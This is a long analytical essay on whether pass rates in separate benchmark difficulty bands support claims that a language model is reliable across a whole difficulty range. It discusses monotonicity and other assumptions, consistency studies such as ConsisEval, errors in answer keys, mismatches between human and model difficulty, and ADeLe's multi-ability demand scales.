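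The items that best locate a model's ability are poor direct evidence that the model is reliable. Suppose an evaluator wants to show 99% success on items 5 units below the model's ability. Testing those items directly takes 299 trials without a failure. With the formula, 100 items at the model's own level are enough to estimate its ability to within about 0.4 units either way, which puts the predicted success rate on the easy items between 99.0% and 99.5%. This method uses a third as many items, but it relies on the formula's assumption that success approaches 100% as items get easier, which rules out careless mistakes on easy items. If the model does make such mistakes, only the 299 easy items would reveal them.

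### No assumption about the curve

The same question arises when an evaluator joins several bands into one claim. To exclude sampling error, suppose that each tested band contains unlimited items and that the evaluator knows the model's success curve is at least 0.9 at every difficulty in those bands. The difficulty scale runs from 0 to 1, and the tested bands run from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1, leaving a coverage gap between 0.4 and 0.6. The derivations below use standard mathematics but don't come from a published source.

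If the evaluator assumes nothing about the shape of the curve, passing the bands implies nothing about performance in the gap. Any curve that fits the test results can have its value at difficulty 0.5 changed to any number from 0 to 1. No test item has that difficulty, so the new curve predicts the same results. This holds however many bands the evaluator tests, however many items each band contains, and however high the scores are, as long as some difficulty remains untested.

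Few people would take the zero seriously, because a model that can solve problems slightly easier and slightly harder than a given problem can probably solve that one too. This inference depends on an assumption about how success varies with difficulty, and two such assumptions lead to quite different claims.

### Monotonicity

Suppose that monotonicity holds, meaning that the success curve never rises as items get harder, and that the model succeeds with probability at least 0.9 at some difficulty h. Its success probability is then at least 0.9 at every easier difficulty too. A pass at the top of the range therefore guarantees a success probability of at least 0.9 across the whole range, including the gap.

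If passing a harder band implies passing every easier one, the easier bands are redundant. A developer who trusts this assumption could run only the research-level benchmark and claim competence in everything down to school arithmetic. The easier results would matter only if the model failed the hardest band, when they would help locate where performance drops.

A real pass is an average over a band, though, and this shortens the claim. With monotonicity, no item in the band has a higher success probability than the easiest one, so the easiest must be at or above the average. A 90% average in the hardest band thus supports a 90% claim up to the *bottom* of that band. Further up, the guarantee weakens. Pick an item and let s be the share of the band's items that are at least as hard as it. Those items have success probabilities no higher than the chosen item's, and the rest can't exceed 1.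 If m is the average, the chosen item's success probability is therefore at least

1 − (1 − m) / s.

With m = 0.9, the guarantee is 0.9 at the bottom of the band, 0.8 halfway up, and zero for the hardest tenth of the items. So even assuming full monotonicity, a 90% average on a research-level benchmark supports a 90% claim only up to the difficulty of its easiest problems.

Monotonicity also depends on how the items are ordered. Ranking them by a model's own success rates guarantees monotonicity for that model, but such a ranking predicts nothing. The assumption is informative only when the difficulty scale comes from another source, such as expert ratings or other models' results. For GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, NIST reports that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for 22 language models.

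Psychometricians, who study how to measure human abilities, call a difficulty order that holds for everyone *invariant item ordering*. This condition is stricter than the starting assumption of most test theories, that stronger test-takers do better than weaker ones on each item. *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Last Series*, a study of a reasoning test, describes two models for right-or-wrong items. Both make the basic assumption, but only one also requires the items to keep the same difficulty order for everyone.

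The order can change when some items separate strong and weak test-takers more sharply than others do. The two-parameter version of the logistic formula allows for this by multiplying (ability − difficulty) by a slope for each item. Suppose item A has difficulty 1 and slope 2, and item B has difficulty 0 and slope 0.5:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 0 | 12% | 50% |
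| Model with ability 3 | 98% | 82% |

Item A is the harder item for the weaker model but the easier one for the stronger model. Both models behave exactly as the formula predicts, and the stronger one does better on both items, but no single order of difficulty is right for both models. If a benchmark's designers rated A as harder because it has the higher difficulty value, the stronger model would violate monotonicity even though its results are not unusual.

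Item order can also change in questionnaires, where a "difficult" item is one that few people agree with. *The Crit coefficient in Mokken scale analysis* gives an example from a survey about industrial smells. Whether people were more likely to keep their windows closed or to look for the source of the smell depended on how many other coping strategies they reported. According to *Advances in nonparametric item response theory for scale construction in quality-of-life research*, an invariant ordering is "rarely achieved for the whole set of items". Questionnaires aren't mathematics problems, so this is only a reason to check whether benchmark items keep their order, by comparing models' results on hard and easy problems.

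### A limit on how fast the curve changes

An evaluator who doubts monotonicity may still believe that success probability doesn't change sharply between neighbouring difficulties. Let L be the most that success probability can change per unit of difficulty. If L is 2, success probability can differ by at most 0.2 between two difficulties that are 0.1 apart.

Suppose the curve is at least m at both edges of a gap of width g. Every difficulty inside the gap lies within g/2 of the nearer edge, so the curve can have fallen by at most L × g/2 by the time it gets there. Success inside the gap is therefore at least

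m − L × g/2.

In the example, m is 0.9, L is 2 and the gap from 0.4 to 0.6 has width 0.2, so the guarantee is 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7. No better guarantee is possible without a further assumption, because a curve that falls steadily from 0.9 at one edge to 0.7 in the middle, then rises steadily to 0.9 at the other edge, stays within the limit and fits all the test results.

The result is sensitive to both numbers. With a pass mark of 0.9, the guaranteed success probability inside the gap is:

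| Width of the gap | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.875 | 0.85 | 0.775 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

By the same arithmetic, an evaluator who wants to guarantee at least 0.85 with L = 2 can't leave any gap wider than 0.05, and the widest gap determines the guarantee for the whole range.

The weak point is L, which the evaluator can't work out from the band scores because the steepest part of the curve may lie in the gap. Real curves can be steep. Gemini 3 Flash's score, for example, fell 62 points between neighbouring tiers of cipher puzzles. L also depends on the units of difficulty. Stretching one part of the scale makes the curve look gentler there, so a limit on its steepness means little on a scale of four unevenly spaced labels. The one-parameter formula does supply a limit of a quarter per unit of difficulty,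 but anyone who accepts that formula has already accepted monotonicity and doesn't need the weaker bound.

The bound is also hard to apply in practice because it depends on the curve's height at the edges of the gap, which a band's average doesn't give. A model could average 95% in the lower band but drop to 70% by difficulty 0.4. To use the bound, the evaluator needs many items right beside the gap.

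### Above the hardest item, and the case for the easier bands

None of these assumptions guarantees the pass mark on items harder than the hardest one tested. Monotonicity limits how high the success rate can be on harder items but not how low, so the rate could drop to zero immediately. A limit L on the rate of change gives a lower bound, but that bound falls quickly as difficulty increases. With L = 2, a model that scores 0.9 on the hardest items tested must score at least 0.8 on items 0.05 harder, but the lower bound reaches zero for items 0.45 harder. Developers can safely say that a model is "at least" research level if they mean the level of the items they tested, but they need another argument to include the next level up.

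The case for testing every band rests on doubting monotonicity, the assumption that a model that passes harder items will also pass easier ones. If that assumption held, passing the hardest band would make the easier bands unnecessary. A developer who rejects it needs every band, but also loses the usual reason for ignoring the gaps between them. It is inconsistent to run the school-level test because passing hard items doesn't guarantee passing easy ones, and then to assume that the model can handle the untested difficulties because it passed harder items.

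A compromise is to assume that monotonicity nearly holds, so that a model's success rate at an easier difficulty is never more than some amount e below its rate at a harder one. A pass at 0.9 then implies a success rate of at least 0.9 − e at every easier difficulty. If e is 0.05, the claim is at least 85% over the whole range, with no need to know L. This assumption is probably closest to what people have in mind when they informally combine band scores. Results on the easier bands can show that e is too small. For example, success rates of 95% on hard items and 80% on easy ones would refute a value of 0.05. But passing the easier bands can't prove that 0.05 is large enough in the gaps between bands.

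### Whether evaluations need a theory of capability

An evaluator who picks one of these assumptions makes a claim about what ability is and how it produces right and wrong answers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that every evaluation depends on such a claim and that most evaluators don't state it. A score is evidence of ability only if a claim of this kind connects the two. They want evaluators to state it in advance, as designers of educational tests do.

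Item response theory is one of several candidate theories they describe. Plain averaging corresponds to another, classical test theory, in which a score is a true score plus random error and every question counts equally. In a cognitive diagnostic model, a test-taker has or lacks each skill, and each question requires certain skills. For example, the sum 3 + 4 − 1 requires addition and subtraction. A test-taker with both skills answers correctly except for an occasional slip, and one who lacks either can only guess or find a shortcut.

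These theories differ on how bands can be joined. Plain averaging describes only the items in the test and gives no basis for claims about others. Under the one-parameter formula, a pass supports claims about every easier item. Under a skills model, a pass on hard items supports claims about easier items that use the same skills, but not about an easy item that needs a skill absent from the hard test.

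Jo and Wilson tried four theories on seven small open models, using eight tasks such as spotting sarcasm and deciding whether words belong to a category. Averaging and item response theory mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model had the same accuracy on the sarcasm and word-category tasks, so comparing accuracies would suggest it was equally skilled at both. Item response theory gave it a lower ability on sarcasm because the word-category questions were harder.

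They also think theories built for people must be changed to fit AI. Most such theories treat mistakes as random noise, while language models' mistakes often depend on the wording. Rephrasing the questions changed the small models' accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and that of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini by roughly 0 to 8 points on a film-recommendation task. Since the same few people often write all of a benchmark's questions in a similar style, errors caused by the style can affect a whole band at once. The small-sample bounds don't account for this.

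The meaning of "capability" is open to dispute. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper also distinguishes having a competence from displaying it on a given occasion. A model that usually adds fractions correctly but gets one wrong may still have the competence, but the error counts against a range claim because such a claim is about the probability of success.

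One could object that benchmarks are engineering tools. Developers need a quick way to check whether the latest change helped, and accuracy is easy to calculate and explain. If it tracks the results they care about, they can tolerate some vagueness about what it measures. Jo and Wilson reply that such benchmarks are legitimate, but that using them still involves assumptions about which differences matter, and that stating those assumptions would prevent misunderstandings when others reuse the scores. The objection seems right for a team comparing two versions of its own model, which needs no theory to see that one solves more problems. It doesn't help a developer who wants to certify a range, because the certificate covers items the model was never tested on.

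Others would judge a benchmark by whether it predicts what happens in use, such as failures after deployment or user satisfaction, without asking what hidden ability it measures. This objection is stronger against Jo and Wilson, who accept that real-world performance is the final test and claim only that an explicit theory makes clear what a score is supposed to predict. If band scores reliably predicted failures across the whole range, an evaluator could use them without knowing why. But showing this would take records of real failures at every level of difficulty, including the levels between the bands, and a developer with those records would have little need to infer anything from the benchmarks.

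How much theory to require is a harder question. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that developers should specify the mechanism behind a claimed capability, not just the behaviour it produces, and derive the test from that specification. The paper acknowledges that this yields only candidate criteria, which still need testing. Claims about a difficulty range describe behaviour, and few developers could identify the mechanism behind that behaviour. Jo and Wilson ask for less. On their proposed "Evaluation Card", evaluators would state what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation they held fixed, and whether the conclusion still holds under a different theory.

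For a range claim, the card could be as short as "success on easier items is never more than five points below success on harder ones, with difficulty rated by experts". Jo and Wilson don't think any one theory is best. Writing an assumption down lets other researchers see which results would prove it wrong, though it doesn't make the assumption true.

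## Whether models that solve hard problems also solve easier ones

The most direct way to check monotonicity is to give a model two problems, one clearly easier than the other, and measure how often it solves only the harder one. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested 732 such pairs. The researchers believed theirs was the first systematic study of this failure, which they called *hard-to-easy inconsistency*.

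The ConsisEval benchmark covers school mathematics, short programming tasks and following written instructions. The easy problems came from public benchmarks such as GSM8K. GPT-4 drafted several harder versions of each one, and human annotators chose the best draft and corrected it where necessary. The hard problem had to require all the steps or knowledge needed for the easy one, plus more. In one pair, the easy question gives the number of houses and the number of bedrooms in each, and asks for the total number of bedrooms. The hard question adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the total number of windows.

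### The consistency score

A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so Yang and colleagues estimated its chance of solving each problem from repeated attempts. They then calculated

consistency score = sum of P(easy) × P(hard) / sum of P(hard),

where both sums run over all the pairs. The result is the chance that a model solves an easy problem, given that it has solved the harder partner. Pairs whose hard problem the model usually solves count the most.

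Here are two imaginary models that each take three pairs. They do equally well on the hard problems but differ on the easy ones:

| Pair | Chance on the hard problem, both models | Chance on the easy problem, model A | Chance on the easy problem, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Model A's consistency score is (0.90 + 0.45 + 0.05) / 1.5, or 93%. Model B's is (0.45 + 0.45 + 0.10) / 1.5, or 67%. Both models average 80% on the easy problems, and their consistency scores would also be 80% if success on a hard problem were unrelated to success on its easy partner. The difference between a model's consistency score and its accuracy on the easy problems therefore measures how strongly success on a hard problem predicts the result on its easy partner.

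GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average consistency score of the 19 models in the study, at 92.2%:

| | Hard problems | Easy problems | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 80.8% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| Instructions | 74.4% | 84.2% | 91.8% |
| Mathematics | 92.8% | 96.2% | 96.8% |

The 92.2% is high partly because GPT-4 Turbo solved most of the easy problems anyway. On code, it failed 14.5% of the easy problems overall and 11.9% of those whose harder version it had solved, so the failure rate was less than a fifth lower after a harder success. On instructions, it was nearly half lower. When the model fails an easy problem after solving the harder version, the cause can't be a missing skill, because the harder problem needed the same skills. These failures are more likely to be slips.

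Yang and colleagues also estimated that a model with the same accuracy would score about 93% on code if it were as consistent as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's score was roughly a third of the way from 85.5% to that maximum. The easy problems had been public for years, and if some were in the training data, the consistency scores are probably too high.

A model can satisfy monotonicity and still have a consistency score below 100%. For example, if it has a 90% chance of solving each easy problem and an 80% chance of solving each hard one, its consistency score is 90%. In ConsisEval, all 19 models did better on average on the easy problems than on the hard ones in all three subjects, so any exceptions were in individual pairs.

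Yang and colleagues examined some pairs of math problems where GPT-4 seemed more likely to solve the hard problem than the easy one. One easy problem included unnecessary information, and GPT-4 reached the right answer but then added another step. In another case, it correctly worked out that it needed Tuesday's dancing time but then used Thursday's. It also started counting from day 1 instead of day 0. They could not explain why GPT-4 made these ordinary mistakes on the easy problems but not on the paired hard ones.

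### Errors at the easy end of the scale

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues looked at the whole success curve instead of pairs in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They studied 32 models released between 2020 and 2023, from OpenAI's GPT family (including two versions of GPT-4), Meta's LLaMA family and the open BLOOM project.

The models answered questions in five areas: adding numbers of up to 100 digits, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city near a given place, answering science questions, and transforming information, such as reordering a list of drugs. For most of these, Zhou and colleagues found a simple feature that matched people's sense of difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They then used a survey to convert these features to a common scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people that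 respondents expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 has a difficulty of about 35, and unscrambling a three-letter word about 18.

Accuracy fell as difficulty rose for nearly every model, so people's expectations were a useful guide. But accuracy was below 100% even on the easiest items. No LLaMA model reached 60% on these items in any area, after adjusting for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect from the easiest questions up to medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues concluded that larger models and more training on human feedback had not eliminated errors in any range of low difficulty.

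A curve that starts at 85% and then falls is compatible with monotonicity, but it contradicts the one-parameter formula's assumption that success approaches 100% as items get easier. For these models, a prediction of 99% success on easy items would have been badly wrong.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers may have caused the problem by adding more difficult material to the training data. Yang and colleagues have some evidence against this. They trained a small Llama model on 2,500 GSM8K problems, varying the share of hard ones. The model's consistency generally rose with that share and was highest when 80% of the problems were hard. They tested only one small model on one type of problem, so the cause remains open.

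The *Nature* study was already dated when it came out. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), the linguistics researcher Pablo Haya Coll reported trying some of the study's examples on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. He saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Another researcher, Andreas Kaltenbrunner, objected that anagrams, long sums and geography are particularly hard for language models and that few people use models for these tasks.

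In a separate document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected hand-picked failures by o1-preview and three other newer models. For example, o1-preview unscrambled the letters of "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy", which needs three m's, instead of "yummy". Neither these examples nor Haya Coll's informal test can show how often newer models fail on easy items.

### Wrong answer keys

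If the answer key is wrong, a model can solve an easy problem and still appear to fail it. ConsisEval could have this problem. Yang and colleagues describe checking the new hard problems, but they took the answers to the easy ones from the original benchmarks. GPT-4 Turbo missed only 3.8% of the easy mathematics problems, and faulty GSM8K questions could account for much of that.

Vendrow and colleagues measured this effect by comparing the errors of 24 models before and after cleaning fifteen older benchmarks. Faulty questions or answers accounted for 48% of the apparent errors on GSM8K and 77% on SVAMP (a simpler set of word problems), but only 10% on a test of what pronouns refer to. They checked every remaining error by hand, so wrong answer keys don't explain them.

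The cleaned mathematics sets form a rough ladder of difficulty. The first column below combines the three simplest sets, which contain problems such as a single addition:

| Model | Errors on simplest sets (421 questions) | SVAMP (273) | GSM8K (274) | High-school mathematics (268) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
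| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 7 | 7 | 44 |

Errors are generally more common on harder questions, and the few reversals are differences of only one or two questions. Eleven of the 24 models made no errors on the 421 simplest questions, which rules out an average failure rate above about 0.7% on questions like these. So by January 2025, some models were nearly error-free in mathematics, but only on very simple problems.

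Vendrow and colleagues then looked for patterns in the remaining errors and generated more questions of the same kind. When asked which of two events in a passage happened second, three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, named the first event more than 85% of the time. An earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes divided correctly, got a whole number, and rounded it up anyway. In one problem about school buses, it calculated 737 and answered 738. It made this kind of error about 20% of the time when the correct answer was prime. The answer-key objection is especially weak here, because a program generated the questions and a wrong key couldn't produce such a specific pattern.

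Scores on uncleaned benchmarks are harder to interpret. Vals AI stopped testing new models on *MATH 500* because scores had saturated. In January 2026, the best score on its leaderboard was 96.4%, from Gemini 3 Pro. The other 3.6% is 18 problems, but we can't know how many of them Gemini really failed without checking the answers.

Hard benchmarks also contain errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Such errors can lower a model's score on hard problems and so hide an inconsistency. If a model scores 80% on both easy and hard problems, but a tenth of the hard ones have wrong answer keys, its true success rate on the hard problems may be nearer 90%.

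### Newer models on easy and advanced problems

*ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark built from 150 engineering problem templates. Each template is a short program that fills in realistic numbers, writes the question and calculates the answer. Experts labelled 58 templates Easy, 58 Intermediate and 34 Advanced, based on the concepts, mathematics and length of reasoning involved. The 2026 version tests eleven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on 15 problems from each template.

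All eleven models scored lower on Advanced than on Easy, by 0.6 to 18.1 percentage points. After a correction for testing so many models, only the weakest, gpt-oss-20b, showed a statistically reliable drop. A different test found reliable drops for four models. For most models, the evidence is too weak to confirm a drop, and with only 34 Advanced templates, the benchmark could easily miss a small one. But none of the results suggest that models do worse on easier problems. That all eleven scored lower is some evidence of a general drop, though weaker than eleven independent results would be, because the models answered the same problems.

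The expert labels also poorly predict when the strongest models will fail. The top five scored between 94% and 98% even on Advanced templates. The number of intermediate results needed for a solution predicted failure better. When Gull and colleagues pooled the models, each additional intermediate result raised the odds of a wrong answer by about a fifth. At that rate, five more would raise a 5% chance of failure to about 12%.

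Wrong answer keys are less of a concern here, because three experts certified every template and solved an example by hand before seeing the official answer. The automatic marking is less reliable. When experts reviewed a sample of answers that the program had marked wrong, they agreed with the program in 75 of 86 readings, so some of these answers were probably correct.

Experts also read 137 wrong answers from four of the models. Most of the errors were calculation slips, and conceptual errors were rarer on easy problems than on harder ones. The models' failures on easy problems thus tend to resemble those that Yang and colleagues saw in GPT-4, which is two years older.

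### Whether people and models find the same things hard

Most claims about a difficulty range use human levels such as "school" and "research". If different questions are hard for models than for people, a model that fails a question people find easy may not have failed one that is easy for the model.

In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) compared people and models on 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*. Each puzzle gives seven letters, and the solver lists as many words as possible that use only those letters and include one required letter. Tuck and Verma had results from 10,000 human solvers for each puzzle and ran 39 configurations of models from the Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini families.

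Words that fewer people found were also words that models tended to miss, but the correlation was modest, between 0.28 and 0.42 on a scale where 1 would mean the same order. Some words were easy for people and very hard for models:

| Word | People who found it | Model configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| data | 91% | 94% |
| papa | 89% | 96% |
| annotation | 86% | 97% |
| loll | 83% | 98% |

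The miss rates are high partly because 30 of the 39 configurations were versions of Qwen3, and even the best of these found only 23% of all the words. But weak models can't explain the whole result. Even if every Qwen3 configuration had missed "data" every time, the other nine configurations would have had to miss it about 73% of the time to produce the overall miss rate of 94%.

The results also call for caution because the human solvers could use hints, such as a list of the remaining words' starting letters and lengths, which make some words look easier than they are. Omitting "data" from a long list is also different from failing a question about it. The word is surely in the models' vocabulary, and they would probably recognise it as valid if asked, but the study shows that they often don't produce it in this kind of search.

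Does a model's own judgement give a better scale? Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, a single-author preprint, tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level problems in microeconomics. In a separate conversation, each model rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. Akimitsu also made a second version of every problem by adding an irrelevant passage that left the answer and the method unchanged. These are the results, with each model's ratings of the original problems sorted into four groups:

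| Model's rating of the problem | Correct, original version | Correct, with irrelevant passage | Original never solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 14.2% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 12.8% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 20.4% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 42.3% |

The models could pick out the hardest problems, but their ratings were little help in distinguishing the rest. Accuracy was essentially the same in the two easiest groups, and the overall correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. The table pools models of very different strength, so a weak model that rated everything as easy would bring the correlation closer to zero even if strong models judged difficulty well.

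The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by about 12 points overall, and by the most on problems that the models had rated as easy. With the passage added, the models did no better on the group they had rated easiest than on the third group. Akimitsu points out that this is partly because accuracy can't fall on problems that a model never solves, which were three times as common in the hardest group as in the easiest. But the passage clearly made problems harder for the models without adding any necessary steps, and a difficulty scale based on the steps in the solution would miss this.

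The objection that human difficulty is the wrong scale considerably weakens the word-puzzle study as evidence against monotonicity. If "data" is generally hard for models to produce in this puzzle, it is a hard item on a scale made for models, and missing it is unsurprising. The objection applies less to ConsisEval, whose pairs are based on the steps and knowledge a problem requires rather than on people's judgments of difficulty. Even in ConsisEval, an easy problem can require something extra, such as ignoring information that only the hard version uses.

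A developer who says that a model can do everything up to graduate level is using a human scale of difficulty. A failure on a task that people find easy therefore counts against that claim, however hard the task is for models.

### Luck from one attempt to the next

Models also produce apparent inconsistencies by chance, solving a hard problem and failing an easier one that they were more likely to solve. If a model has a 95% chance of solving any easy problem and a 90% chance of solving any hard one, and it attempts each problem in a pair once, it will solve only the hard one 4.5% of the time. On ConsisEval's 298 mathematics pairs, that would give about 13 apparent inconsistencies.

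Repeated attempts reduce this problem but don't remove it. To save money on commercial models, Yang and colleagues stopped sampling if a small first batch contained at least one correct answer. With so few attempts and hundreds of pairs, some hard problems will look more solvable than the easy problems paired with them by chance. GPT-4 did make the mistakes given as examples, but they don't prove that it was more likely to solve the harder problem in those pairs.

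The 15 versions of each EngTrace template give a better idea of how much is due to chance. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the top model, averaged 98.8%. If its errors were spread evenly at random, it would solve all 15 versions of about 83% of the templates. It did so for 90%, so its errors were somewhat concentrated in particular templates. The difference is much larger for gpt-oss-20b, which averaged 80.8% and solved all 15 versions of 31% of the templates, compared with about 4% expected by chance. But no model failed all 15 versions of more than five templates, and most failures were on types of problem that the model could sometimes solve.

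The patterns that Vendrow and colleagues found are too strong to be luck, since a model that names the wrong event more than 85% of the time is doing worse than a coin toss. Akimitsu's problems with no successes in ten attempts are also consistent failures, at least at the study's temperature setting of zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. These problems made up 14.2% of the cases that models had rated easiest. Akimitsu doesn't publish the problems, so outsiders can't easily check whether a few wrong answer keys contributed to the failures. Wrong keys are less likely to explain the effect of the irrelevant passage, because both versions of a problem have the same key.

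Chance can explain why a model fails an easy problem after solving a harder one, but the model's success rate on easy problems can still be too low. If it has an 85% chance of solving each easy problem, a claim that it succeeds at least 90% of the time throughout the difficulty range is false, even if every failure is random. Chance therefore doesn't undermine Zhou and colleagues' main finding, which concerns the success rate on easy items and comes from thousands of answers. Some of those failures depend on wording, since they averaged each result over 15 wordings of the question. They also found that some wordings did relatively well on hard items and worse on easy ones, so a user who picks a prompt by testing it on hard questions may get less reliable answers to easy ones.

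### How far success can drop on easier items

An evaluator who assumes that monotonicity nearly holds has to choose e, the largest amount by which success on easier items can fall below success on harder ones. For averages over broad bands, these studies are consistent with a small e. In ConsisEval and EngTrace, average success is never lower on the easy items than on the hard ones. In the cleaned mathematics sets, the models in the table show reversals of less than one percentage point. The largest reversal in Akimitsu's table, where the groups are ordered by the models' own ratings, is 4.4 points, between the two easiest groups with the irrelevant passage added.

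For narrow types of question, no small value of e is safe. Gemini 1.5 Pro made 22 errors on 557 questions in the three cleaned reading tests, an average accuracy of 96%, but it failed more than 85% of the generated questions about which event came second. A band can average 96% even if nearly 5% of its items are of a type that the model solves only 15% of the time. Drawing more items from the same band would barely change the average. Vendrow and colleagues found the pattern by reading the model's reasoning on individual failures, then writing a program to produce more questions of the same form.

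## Tasks that differ in kind as well as in difficulty

Two benchmarks can be about equally hard for a model for different reasons. A small DeepSeek reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, scored 61.8% on the Easy set of OlymMATH, a collection of olympiad-style problems, and 59.1% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rated the questions' demands and found that GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but much more knowledge of the natural and applied sciences. Teaching the model more chemistry would probably raise its GPQA score but do little for its OlymMATH score.

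### An example with two abilities

Suppose that every task draws on only two abilities, reasoning and specialist knowledge. Each item has a *demand level* for each ability, a rating from 0 to 5 of how much of that ability it requires. Two models attempt two items:

| Item | Reasoning demand | Knowledge demand | Success, strong reasoner | Success, knowledgeable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long logic puzzle | 4 | 1 | 95% | 25% |
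| Question about a rare disease | 1 | 4 | 25% | 95% |

Both items have an average success rate of 60%, so a designer who measures difficulty by that rate would put them in the same band, even though neither model has a 60% chance of success on either item.

The developer tests the strong reasoner on an easy benchmark, with both demands at 0 or 1, and on a hard benchmark of logic puzzles. The model passes both, and the developer claims that it can handle the whole difficulty range. The rare-disease question lies within that range by the designer's measure, but the model fails it three times out of four. Adding puzzles of medium difficulty wouldn't reveal the problem, because the gap is in knowledge, which neither benchmark tests above level 1.

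A model can pass a separate test of each ability and still miss the pass mark on items that need both. Suppose another model solves 92% of items with demands (4, 1) and 92% of items with demands (1, 4), so it passes both sets at 90%. Items with demands (4, 4) need both abilities. If the model fails these items only when it falls short on at least one of the two abilities, its failure rate is at most 8% + 8% = 16%, so its success rate is at least 84%. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the success rate is about 85%, still below the pass mark. The actual rate may be lower, because a combined task may also require something extra, such as working out which of many facts matters at each step of a long argument. Without some assumption about how the model can fail combined items, passing both sets doesn't guarantee any particular success rate on them.

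Monotonicity also supports fewer inferences when tasks require several abilities. A model that succeeds at (4, 4) should also succeed at (2, 3), where both demands are lower. But success at (4, 1) is no reason to expect success at (2, 3), because the second item needs more knowledge. A pass in the hardest band therefore supports claims only about items that are no more demanding in any respect than the items passed. The problem pairs used to study hard-to-easy inconsistency met this condition, since each hard problem contained all the steps of its easy partner, but items from two benchmarks with different designers may not.

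### How ADeLe measures demands and abilities

Zhou and colleagues built a system called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", to rate tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long the task takes. Volume is rated separately because a longer task can be harder without being more advanced. For example, ten simple additions marked as one question are harder to get completely right than a single addition, but the mathematics is the same. In addition to the 18 scales, ADeLe rates how hard it is to guess the answer.

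Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels 0 to 5+, with three example questions per level. A standard psychology puzzle, in which Sally looks for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away, might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. For knowledge, the levels correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. To make levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues aimed for about one person in 10^(level − 1) to be able to solve an item, or about one in a thousand at level 4. They call this a rule of thumb and leave proper calibration to future work.

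They applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Rating the items by hand would have taken far too long, so GPT-4o rated every item on every scale, producing 289,944 ratings. According to the counts on the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*, about a third of the items come from MMLU-Pro. Only 29 come from the language part of LiveBench.

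Zhou and colleagues next ran 15 models on all the items and plotted a success curve for each model on each scale. When a model fails an item that needs both advanced chemistry and advanced logic, either demand might be the cause. At each level of the scale being plotted, the researchers therefore kept only items with no higher demand on any other scale. For Llama 3.1 405B on natural-science knowledge, this left 3,785 items. The filter helps less at the top of the scale, because an item at level 5 for science can also be at level 5 for everything else. Part of a curve's fall may still come from other demands rising along with the plotted one.

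The *ability score* is the demand level at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. For natural science, Llama's ability score was 4.3 and its average on the 3,785 items was 62%. Repeating the level-5 items 500 times would push that average below 40% without changing the ability score.

A model with an ability of 4.3 fails half the items at level 4.3, so that score doesn't support a range claim at 90% up to that level. On a logistic curve, the 90% point is below the 50% point by 2.2 divided by the slope. Two models with the same ability score can therefore have quite different reliable ranges. With an ability of 4.3, a model whose slope is 1 per level reaches 90% only at level 2.1, while one whose slope is 2 reaches it at level 3.2.

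Zhou and colleagues also had to make an assumption about the upper end of each curve, so they added an artificial point of zero success at level 20 and gave it half of the total weight in the fit. The curve's shape above level 5 is therefore largely assumed, and the ability scores above 5 that some of the stronger models received are extrapolations.

### What the benchmarks turned out to cover

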